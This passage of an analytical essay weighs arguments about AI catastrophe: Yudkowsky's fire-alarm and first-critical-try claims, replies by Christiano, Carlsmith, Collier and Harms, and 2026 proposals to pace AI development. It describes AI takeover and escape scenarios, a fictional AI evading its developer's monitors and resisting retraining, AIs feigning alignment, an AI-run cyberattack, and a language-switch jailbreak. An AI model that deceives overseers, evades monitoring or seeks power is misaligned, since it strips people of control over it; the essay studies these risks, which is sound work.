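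Later research on bystanders gives her some support. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which the presence of others held people back less when a situation seemed dangerous. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* goes further, saying that the presence of others can make people more likely to help in dangerous emergencies. It also cites a study of security-camera footage from three countries, in which somebody intervened in nine out of ten incidents of public aggression. But those bystanders could see the violence, while the danger from AI is unclear, like smoke that might be steam. These findings therefore apply mainly to people who are already convinced that the danger is real.

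Grace's account of how concern spreads is more convincing than Yudkowsky's, because it explains how societies have dealt with so many risks without an alarm. But she admits that the gradual spread of concern is not obviously adequate for AI, and she suspects that people will act together too late. She and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about whether people are paralysed than about whether they will act in time.

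### The argument without a jump

Yudkowsky's social mechanism doesn't require a sudden jump in AI ability. In the experiment, the smoke thickened gradually, and students sat in it until they coughed. Small steps may even make each sign easier to explain away, since a system only slightly better than the last gives nobody a particular reason to change their mind.

Yudkowsky's argument from failed forecasts is weaker if progress is smooth. If AGI depends on insights that arrive unpredictably, waiting for it is like rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start and still twenty just before the 1 comes up. This is why he expected people to know little more about the date shortly before AGI than they did in 2017.

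Steady progress on a measurable scale is different because each step shortens the remaining distance. Wright and Fermi were predicting whether something would work at all, and they had no record of it working a little better each year. AI forecasters now have such a record in METR's time horizons. They still don't know which point on the scale is dangerous, so they can estimate when AI will reach a given level more easily than they can predict what will happen when it does.

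The claim that agreement will come too late depends on how much time passes between undeniable evidence and the point of no return. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence becomes undeniable when AI's time horizon is five doublings short of that point. At METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, people would have nearly three years to act. At the latest estimate of 3.6 months, they would have eighteen months. If a single new system covered all five doublings, they would have no time. A jump would therefore make the argument succeed, but fast continuous progress might also be enough.

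Secrecy could have the same effect as a sudden jump in capabilities. Yudkowsky gave a substantial probability to a future in which the public sees little sign of AGI until it arrives, as most people learned of atomic weapons from the news about Hiroshima. Progress inside a secret project could be smooth and still look like a leap to everyone outside. Gradual progress gives the public time to react only if developers release their systems, or at least report what those systems can do, soon after building them.

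### Building an alarm in advance

Grace suggests designing an alarm for AI, as people do for fires. Researchers would choose measurable benchmarks that leave little room for personal judgement, and persuade respected institutions to agree beforehand on what the benchmarks mean and what precautions should follow. They would then carefully measure AI's progress towards the benchmarks and publicise the results. She also proposes an equivalent of a fire warden, someone inside a company with the authority to halt a project.

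Published trends provide part of a clear warning. A worried official can cite METR's plot of the length of tasks AI can complete, rather than a hunch. But nobody has committed to act when AI reaches a particular point on that plot, and a warning is of little use if the people who receive it don't know how to respond.

Developers' own capability thresholds come closer to a clear warning. Several companies have said in advance which dangerous abilities would require them to strengthen their safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model had crossed it. A smoke detector should work in roughly the same way, since it is worth leaving a building before anyone has proved that it is on fire.

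Gradual progress makes such thresholds more useful, because developers can test each model before the next one is much more capable. A sudden jump could carry a model past several thresholds between tests. But even with gradual progress, a company's threshold gives everyone else only a weak warning. The company that measures the model also pays for the precautions, and it can rewrite the threshold. Its rivals have not promised to respond. The measurements are also uncertain enough that a company could often argue in good faith that its model is still below the threshold.

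Yudkowsky was sceptical of any such proposal. He noted that nobody had described a convincing alarm, explained how much time would remain after it rang, and said which work should wait until then. He expected that if someone did, the next person would propose something completely different.

Another pessimistic reply is that gradual change lets people get used to each step. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer, notes that AI has shown various proposed signs of AGI without most people concluding that AGI was imminent. By the time a system passes a test that once seemed remarkable, its users have spent months with one that almost passed. Smooth progress may therefore make people less inclined to respond than a sudden jump would, even though it gives them more time.

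Grace proposes that people write down beforehand what would make them act, so they can notice if their standards have slipped. This works for an individual or a company that wants to keep its word, but writing down a trigger is not enough to persuade anyone who never agreed to it.

### The prediction against events since 2023

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 resembled a fire alarm in some ways, since many people saw what AI could do at about the same time, and attention to AI safety grew afterwards. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so researchers who worried about extinction could now point to prominent people who shared their concern.

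By autumn 2026 the worry had spread well beyond researchers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government.

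Pluralistic ignorance depends on people hiding their concern from one another, and a published poll makes it harder for people to believe they are worried alone. The poll does not show that Americans expect AGI soon or fear extinction. Many also wanted the government to protect workers, and a truck driver interviewed in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) was most concerned about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

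Political leaders did not converge in the same way. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) describes how the dispute escalated in September. In July, OpenAI's AI models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited the attack in an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. By then, more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked for tools to slow automated AI development.

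On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that there was too much alarm. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump grouped the warnings with climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. His adviser David Sacks had blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

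But Trump's position was not steady. The day before the hoax posts, *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported that he was not against some guardrails. In early November he was again open to them and said that the risks could be managed, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (Reuters, 2026). This looks more like Grace's picture than Yudkowsky's, because concern about AI had become a political position that people could take up, attack or soften. But Grace describes concern building step by step, which suggests more consistency than Trump showed.

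The two most powerful governments did begin to talk about AI. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) had contrasted Trump's dismissal of the risks with worry in Europe and China, but in November Trump discussed AI with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Trump had moved away from dismissing the risks, but two leaders can accept that a danger deserves discussion without agreeing on how near it is or what to do.

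No event has produced general agreement that AGI is close and that a particular response is due, so Yudkowsky's central prediction has held so far. Even after AI models attacked another company, the head of a leading AI company and the president took opposite sides. Yudkowsky was also right that milestones would not settle the argument. He imagined future sceptics saying that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation, and the argument has continued even though AI systems now do both.

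He wrongly expected the heads of major AI research groups to go on dismissing the fear of extinction until the end. Several of them have signed statements about it or called for a slowdown. He also thought that any general panic would be unrelated to the real state of AI, started by something like a Hollywood film and focused on fairly trivial dangers. But the warnings of September 2026 drew on a real attack and on AI's growing ability to build its successors. People who worry about AI also no longer have to fear looking foolish in the way he described, at least in the United States, where most adults think AI is moving too fast.

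Nobody can yet say whether he was right that agreement would come too late. He allowed that a working AGI might itself be an unmistakable sign, and people disagree about whether today's best systems count as AGI. The time to act could be short. Amodei feared in his essay that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July might be able to take over the entire internet. People might recover from that. But if his estimate is right, the July attack gave about a year's warning of a far larger one. His reasoning doesn't require AI to improve by a sudden leap.

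## The argument that the first serious failure is the last

AI developers could study the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face afterwards and change their methods. The first-try argument is about a failure that would leave nobody able to do that.

Yudkowsky set out this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of forty-three reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone. He writes that people can solve very difficult problems with enough tries, and that with unlimited retries they would learn within a hundred years which alignment ideas work. But he argues that at some level of ability a misaligned AI could kill everyone, and developers who ran such a system would get no second attempt. His examples of that level include an AI that could break onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacked.

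Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He would also accept an imperfect result, an AGI that did the necessary work with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. But he thinks developers can't avoid the critical try by building only weak systems, because he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world about two years after the leading one can.

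### Two premises

The argument combines two premises, each of which denies one of the five conditions for trial and error. The first, irreversibility, is that after some point nobody could undo a failure of alignment. The second is that lessons from before that point will not carry over well enough to get people safely past it. The argument needs both premises, because developers could practise on weak systems and then succeed with a strong one if lessons carried over, and they could start again if failures stayed survivable.

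In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares express both premises as a contrast between Before and After. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After, it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Developers can test their methods only Before, but the methods have to work After.

The book's online supplement, quoted in a comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the difficulty with the example of a co-worker called Bob. Someone who wanted to make Bob dictator of a country might first try him out as mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople could beat Bob up and deny him the job, whereas a real dictator could order the army to intimidate parliament. Bob's good behaviour in the town would therefore be weak evidence of how he would behave with real power.

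*AGI Ruin* gives several reasons to expect lessons not to carry over. Developers can't let an AI do something lethal and then correct it, so they must train it in safe conditions and hope that the training holds in dangerous ones. An AI may also learn to look aligned in order to deceive them, and Yudkowsky guesses that about half the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after this deception had begun. Some faults may appear only once an AI really could defeat its makers. A sharp gain in ability might also bring out many faults at once, which is the only one of these reasons that requires a jump in progress.

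### Irreversible failures in space and war

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a longer defence of the argument, takes its main examples from space flight and war. Nobody could repair the Viking 1 lander by hand once it was on Mars, so NASA's engineers built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. This cut the radio link the engineers needed to fix the mistake, and they never regained contact.

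NASA lost a later probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit, despite experience from earlier missions and an excellent understanding of the physics. The most likely cause was an explosion after fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked and built up over eleven months in space. Tests on Earth could not have reproduced those conditions exactly.

The third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. French commanders expected a German attack through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, and probably a week, which would give them time to move troops there. The Germans came through faster. Their invasion was continuous, with one battalion following another, but France couldn't rebuild its defences between battalions, so it had only one chance to win the war even though its soldiers had many chances to win individual fights.

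These cases show that a failure can be irreversible without any jump. They are weaker evidence about whether earlier lessons carry over. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the fatal update, so its engineers had already got much right without being able to reach the lander.

### Christiano's distinction

Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two premises. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can still learn from experiments and failures before it. For example, they can build small models of alignment failures and try to improve their tools for understanding what happens inside an AI system.

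He also doubts that developers will ever have to make their methods work across a drastic change in intelligence, because they can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises. He thinks researchers can study deception in advance and, if they solve it, can then see and study the problems it would have hidden.

Christiano worries that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He therefore thinks that needing to succeed on the first critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for science. He also thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, so he is not optimistic that such a failure could be reversed.

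Christiano's accusation is slightly unfair if taken literally. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems", and that they could try to make some later problems appear early so they can observe them. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, which mostly sides with Christiano, says he missed that second passage. But Christiano has found a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. The fact that a mistake would be irreversible doesn't show how likely it is, so Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain that it will happen, needs separate evidence that the lessons from weaker systems will be inadequate.

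### Carlsmith on the critical try

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, pointed out that drinking from a new bottle of water is, in a sense, a first critical try, since a person who found out that it contained deadly poison would not live to use the lesson. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. An irreversible failure is worrying only if there is also some reason to think it fairly likely.

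People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as Carlsmith points out with the example of the moon landing. They generally do this by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough to the real ones to make them confident. He thinks much of the worry about AI is that developers can't practise this way, perhaps because AI systems would actively work against their attempts.

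He ties the critical try to the point when an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could disempower all of humanity if it tried. Until then, people are safe because AI can't take over, whatever its goals are, but afterwards they rely on it not choosing to. Developers might not know when they had reached this point.

Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, and thinks some are much easier to avoid than others.

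| Kind of advantage | What would be enough to disempower humanity | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries, without help from other AI agents | Fairly good, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | A group of AI agents agree to try together | Worse, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many AI agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Worst, because stopping AI agents from communicating doesn't prevent it |
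| Long-term correlation | Many AI agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Better than for the short-term kind, because people have time to correct each case |

To prevent a unilateral advantage, people could spread power widely and keep improving their defences. But they may need a superintelligent AI to stop a superintelligent hacker, or to supervise an AI whose work people can't follow. If these systems could cooperate, they might together have the advantage that none has alone. People could make cooperation harder by restricting how AI agents communicate, or by relying more on AI tools that are not agents.

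Agents might also act at about the same time without any agreement. A war or natural disaster could give many of them an opportunity at once, and one agent's open rebellion could encourage others. If two agents escaped six months apart, people might regain control before the second escape, but they might not if the escapes were a few days apart.

Continuous progress mainly protects against a unilateral advantage, because an AI only slightly better than its rivals would struggle to overpower a world that has those rivals on its side. It protects much less against other kinds of advantage. For example, companies and armies could add AI agents a few at a time until nobody could recover if all the agents turned against people, even though no agent was much better than the one before.

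### Collier and Harms on having one shot

Clara Collier argues most directly that the first-try argument assumes a jump in AI progress without saying so. She does this in *More Was Possible* (2025), her *Asterisk* magazine review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Collier worries about superintelligence herself. But when Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test", she thinks they assume that today's AI is too different from superintelligence to teach us anything about it.

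She argues that people will have more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She adds that AI has improved in fairly predictable ways. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would go from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's in almost no time, but it has spent plenty of time in between.

Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, and replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025). Harms compares superintelligence to a killer asteroid noticed so late that people can try to deflect it only once. Earlier space missions would have taught them a lot, but however closely the task resembled those missions, a miss would kill everyone and rule out a second attempt.

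Harms agrees that a long period with weaker AI would be useful, and compares it to a video game in which players build their skills on weak enemies before facing the final boss. But Harms argues that this period would only let people learn from failures on "related goals that are likely easier". A failed takeover attempt by an AI might provide useful information, but it wouldn't give anyone experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

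Harms is therefore defending the claim that a serious failure would be irreversible, while conceding that earlier lessons have some value. In Harms's view, Yudkowsky considers current alignment work insufficient rather than irrelevant. The asteroid example illustrates having a single attempt well, but it is a poor guide to the odds of success. Engineers can rely on the same laws of motion for every asteroid, and an asteroid does not behave better because people are watching it. AI differs in both respects, which makes it harder to practise for.

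In her reply to Harms, Clara Collier accepted that she had been wrong to say the book's argument depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But she still thought the argument needed a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and the systems before it.

She also objected to how Harms had defined the problem. A misaligned superintelligence "capable of taking over the world" can take it over by definition, but it doesn't follow that every misaligned superintelligence is capable of it. Collier calls taking over the world "a two-place function" because it depends on the world as well as on the AI, so no level of intelligence is enough in itself. The biologists she had asked were very sceptical that an AI could do the bioengineering in takeover stories without many slow experiments in the real world. She expects a huge range of abilities in which AI outperforms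 human experts but can't overthrow humanity alone, and she thinks the outcome will depend on how people, helped by other AI systems, respond while AI is in that range.

Collier is right about this, and Carlsmith's definition agrees, since a decisive advantage is always an advantage over somebody. The same AI might be able to take over a world with weak computer security but not one with strong security. But better defences may only delay the critical point. Defences would have to keep pace with AI indefinitely to prevent it altogether, and people would probably need AI to run them.

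### Whether Sable needs a jump

Collier and her critics also argued about Sable, the AI in the book's fictional takeover. Its developer, Galvanic, leaves it thinking for sixteen hours overnight on some 200,000 specialised chips. Sable realises that it wants new skills and changes itself during training to acquire them. It comes to think in something like a new language, in which Galvanic's alarms no longer detect dangerous ideas. It finds a way to escape from its data centre, and in Collier's summary it takes over the world within months.

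Collier considers this a jump, because no earlier AI in the story could modify itself in that way or make a successful plan to escape. One of her critics answered that Sable's thoughts are not new. Yudkowsky and Soares write that models were already thinking in 2024 about how to avoid retraining. On this view, Sable is only the first to succeed, and any takeover story must include a first success, however gradual the earlier progress.

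The same critic compared the technical advances behind Sable to the differences between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The book gives a real precedent for the alarms. Companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese.

Collier also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of inconsistency. If Sable's abilities are only stronger versions of what earlier models could do, she argued, people should be able to use what they learned from those models to contain it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the safeguards as "clever tricks" that will fail against deep enough capabilities. Collier objected that this conclusion seems obvious only because they describe the safeguards as shallow and the capabilities as deep.

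Another commenter accepted that Sable's new way of thinking both makes it more capable and defeats the monitoring, but suggested that the story did not need the gain in capability. An update might change a model's reasoning enough to get past the monitors without making it more capable. Similarly, a model that started to use sarcasm might confuse an overseer with no sense of humour.

Harms points out that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately delayed an intelligence explosion until after Sable has control, to show that their argument doesn't need one. But too much changes in a single night for the story to count as continuous progress. The argument could still work if the change took two years, but Galvanic would have far more opportunities to discover that its alarms were missing things. Yudkowsky and Soares would then have to explain why it never noticed, or why it noticed and carried on.

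### Many small steps, and the last one

An alignment researcher, commenting under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adapts the story of Bob to gradual progress by replacing him with a series of Bobs, each more capable than the last. They start with an intern's work, go on to manage teams, and may eventually run a real town and then a province. To take the country by surprise, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while not yet perfect at anything else. The researcher expects to see failures that grow over time, so if there is a catastrophe anyway, people will have "had many shots and missed them all".

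On this view, developers only need to carry lessons from each model to the next. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* likewise argues that the alignment methods used on GPT-3 didn't have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only had to deal with the changes since GPT-5.2. It adds that the sharp capability gain Yudkowsky expected had not yet happened.

Other commenters replied that one of these small steps must still cross from Before to After. Developers can improve their monitoring after every failure they catch, but they can't test it beforehand on an AI that really could take over, because that situation is hard to fake. If the monitoring then fails on such an AI, they can't try again. An AI might also have decided, in one brief thought that nobody noticed, not to consider a takeover until it could win, so its behaviour could change abruptly even if its ability rose smoothly.

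The last step is therefore always new in at least one way, but the novelty may not matter. As one commenter points out, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. If Bob has already run a real town, he has had real chances to abuse power, so his record is better evidence than a mock dictator's.

Gradual progress might also produce a warning, in the form of a failed attempt. Carlsmith notes that there may be no exact point at which AI gains a decisive advantage, only a succession of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last. A defender of the first-try argument concedes that an AI with a 10% chance of success might make an attempt if it expected more powerful AI systems to come later. If capability jumped, and took the chance of success from almost nothing to 95%, there would be no stage at which an AI might try and probably fail.

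One critic thinks "last try" would be a better name than "first try". The first general AI systems are too weak to disempower anyone, so developers will probably have many attempts at aligning general AI before any system becomes that powerful. The system that disempowers humanity would be the last attempt. The critic also doubts that this attempt would really be humanity's, because AI would probably have done much of the work on it.

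"Last try" avoids suggesting that developers would have had no practice, but it is accurate only if the try fails. If the system is aligned, developers will probably build more powerful ones, and each will be another critical try. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing, for example, the chance of at least one failure in fifty would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. One success would not end the risk, though earlier, aligned systems might be able to lower it by containing a later failure.

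A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* goes further and denies that there will be any single system to get right. He or she compares AI to genetic engineering that makes each generation slightly more capable. The enhanced people would gradually come to run companies and governments, but nobody could point to the moment when "the superhuman" arrived. On this view, AI might gain control in the same way, and developers could keep fixing its faults, as they did after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved badly in 2023.

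Another commenter answers that the argument requires only a point after which people could not contain a failure, not a single dominant system. A gradual transfer of control could lead to such a point. People might pass it long before any takeover, for instance once the economy depends too heavily on AI for anyone to stop the AI. To rebut the argument, the first commenter would have to show that people could contain a failure at every stage.

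### Certain doom and high risk

People could reach a point where they can't undo a failure even if AI's abilities grow smoothly or people hand over power to it gradually. The second premise, that lessons from earlier systems won't carry over, depends much more on whether progress is gradual. With small steps, earlier systems resemble the dangerous one more closely, and people have more chances to find out which methods stop working as AI improves. Lessons could still fail to carry over, particularly if an AI behaves differently once it can win, but this is no longer close to inevitable.

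Yudkowsky and Soares need it to be close to inevitable, because they present extinction as nearly certain. Collier objects mainly to this certainty. She would accept that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, and she calls their case without a discontinuity "maybe plausible". Harms concedes that the book doesn't prove doom is certain, and that nobody can know exactly how good alignment science will be when the first superintelligence arrives. Kraus's article in *Lawfare* also leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

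Showing that the risk is high requires much less. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that a race to superintelligence would go well, which leaves a double-digit chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answers that this is not the book's claim. He is right, but a one-in-ten chance of extinction would still be far more than people accept from any ordinary technology. It would also fall under Wildavsky's exception for unrecoverable failures.

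Collier thinks the difference matters for policy. If doom is inevitable, people can only make sure nobody builds superintelligence. If it is only possible, they have to compare the risks of different plans and consider how earlier AI systems might change them.

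## The argument that institutions learn too slowly

Even if lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to dangerous ones, people still have to learn those lessons and act on them in time. According to the pacing argument, they won't, because AI changes within months while laws and safety practices take years to change.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow policymaking to an episode in *The Lord of the Rings*. Two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a sentient tree who needs a full day to greet another tree, while an army cuts down his forest. Amodei writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks governments' early measures were at least a year behind. His forecast rests on scaling laws, the regular relationship between computing power and AI ability, which he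 says have held for over a decade, and it does not predict a jump.

### Counting the rounds

A commenter on Wentworth's essay about iterative design argues that the deadline for solving alignment matters more than whether AI progress jumps suddenly. An extremely fast takeoff leaves no rounds of trial and error, while a slow one leaves a limited number, which is better than none but may still be too few. Wentworth accepted the commenter's point that the real problem is an irreversible catastrophe.

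N is roughly the time available divided by the time one round takes:

N = T ÷ r

T is the time from the first failures that teach people something about the coming danger to the point where nobody could undo a failure. A round counts only when people have noticed a problem, found its cause, agreed on a correction and put it into practice, and r is the time this takes.

Suppose that five doublings of AI capability separate the first informative failures from irreversible danger. If each doubling takes seven months, T is 35 months. A regulator that needs 24 months for a round completes one in that time, and a developer that needs four months completes eight. If each doubling instead takes 20% less time than the last (7, 5.6, 4.5, 3.6 and 2.9 months), T falls to about 23.5 months and the regulator completes no rounds, even though capability never jumps.

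The table shows other cases. METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months, and its latest estimate is 3.6 months. The other figures are invented.

| Time taken by the five doublings | T | Regulator's rounds (24 months each) | Developer's rounds (4 months each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years each | 240 months | 10 | 60 |
| Seven months each | 35 months | 1 | 8 |
| Seven months, then 20% less each time | 23.5 months | 0 | 5 |
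| 3.6 months each | 18 months | 0 | 4 |
| 3.6 months, then 20% less each time | 12.1 months | 0 | 3 |
| All five in one new system | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A jump is the extreme case, in which T is zero. The regulator also completes no rounds in three cases where progress is smooth, but completes ten if each doubling takes four years. The pacing argument therefore depends on how fast AI progresses relative to how fast institutions learn. Evidence that AI progress is smooth does little to weaken the argument, while evidence that progress is slow, or that institutions learn quickly, would weaken it a lot.

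More rounds make success more likely but don't guarantee it. If each round had an independent one-in-four chance of producing a method that works, the chance of success would be about 90% with eight rounds, 68% with four, and 25% with one. The real odds could be worse because, as the commenter adds, the problem keeps changing as AI becomes more capable.

The formula also leaves out parallel learning. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring AI developers to be more open about safety, and regulators elsewhere can compare the results without waiting for the states to act one at a time. The managers of the Manhattan Project also saved time by running trials in parallel. But parallel trials can't replace successive ones when people need the result of one trial to design the next.

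### When the learning can start

A long history of gradual progress doesn't necessarily make T long, because people may learn very little from the early part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) explains why he saw little sense in slowing AI down in 2023. He argues that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn how to align later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that one or two extra years with them could greatly reduce the risk.

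Lawmakers faced a similar difficulty. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to create serious dangers, including biological ones, but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them. A law written then could have imposed pointless requirements and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that governments would later have evidence to work from. By June 2026 he thought the evidence was strong enough to justify binding rules.

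This is a reasonable defence of waiting, but waiting leaves fewer rounds of trial and error. If regulators can't learn much until AI is already fairly dangerous, they begin late, when AI is improving fastest. They can recover some of that time by starting early on work that doesn't depend on what they have yet to learn, such as hiring staff and settling who has the authority to act.

Slow institutions can still protect people. Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States and Europe, and he worries that this will delay medicines that AI helps to discover. But companies can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, so a slow review only delays the sale. Slowness leaves the public exposed when companies may proceed until the government stops them, as in most AI development.

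His June proposal would bring AI regulation closer to the system for drugs and aeroplanes. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models, and the government could block the release of any that posed an unacceptable risk of cyberattack, biological attack or loss of control, or of speeding up AI research in ways that worsened those dangers. But developers use their best models internally before releasing them, and much of the acceleration in AI research comes from that use.

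### AI that helps to build AI

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to improve the next generation of AI models. It ranges from using models to write code for filtering data, as AI companies have done for years, to the possibility of a model building its successor without any human involvement. In June, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. By September, Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI.

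The example in which each doubling takes 20% less time than the last represents this kind of feedback. The first five doublings take 23.5 months, and the next five take less than eight. The whole series would never take more than 35 months, however many doublings it contained.

A calculation used to explain Tom Davidson's 2023 model suggests how strong the feedback could become. Suppose that 20,000 good researchers now double the quality of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years of work, and that improvements are a hundred times harder to find by the time AGI arrives. A doubling would then take four million researcher-years. Because training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, the developer of the first AGI could use a tenth of the computing power that trained it to run about a hundred million copies, each as productive per day as a human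 researcher. The copies would do four million researcher-years of work in under a month.

The calculation assumes that the copies can divide up the work and never have to wait. Davidson's model allows for this assumption being wrong. A large training run takes months, and more chips may require new factories, so a hundred million AI researchers might spend much of their time idle. These bottlenecks would also stop the doubling times from shortening indefinitely. Davidson's best guess was still that superintelligence would arrive one to twelve months after AGI. A developer with a four-month round would complete at most three in that time, and a regulator with a two-year round would complete none.

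AI could also shorten the developer's rounds of trial and error by finding faults and testing corrections. If it sped up safety research as much as capability progress, the developer would still get as many rounds as before. AI would probably help a legislature less, since debates, elections and court cases take time for reasons other than a shortage of researchers. Faster AI research may therefore widen the gap between what developers know and what governments have had time to act on.

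### Proposals to slow AI down

People can get more rounds of trial and error by making each one shorter or by slowing AI progress. In 2026 AI developers began to ask for slower progress. Employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July wanted the US government's help, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among them. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the employees wanted the means to coordinate a future slowdown, not an immediate one.

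*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country or worldwide. Sam Altman gave a reason for pacing that closely fits the count of learning rounds. After the attack on Hugging Face, he said that AI might have to develop at a pace that gave society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

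At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would instead require developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could also block a company from training a model or using it internally if doing so posed an unacceptable risk.

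His most specific proposal is that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. During the wait, the developer could test the new model and continue research with the previous one.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its own alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a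 few months apart.

A waiting period needs precise rules, because developers save many versions of a model during training and could dispute which one started the waiting period. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that the developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version it wants to use. The wait would begin on the day the fingerprint is sent, and until it ended the company could use that version only for safety testing. An auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for instance to let the company use a corrected model to counter a harmful one.

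In that scheme the wait would start at ten days and might rise to ninety, because more capable models may have faults that take longer to find. A model might misbehave only during a task that lasts weeks, or only when many copies work together. So a round can need more time while the time available shrinks, which the illustrative table does not account for.

### How much time a waiting period buys

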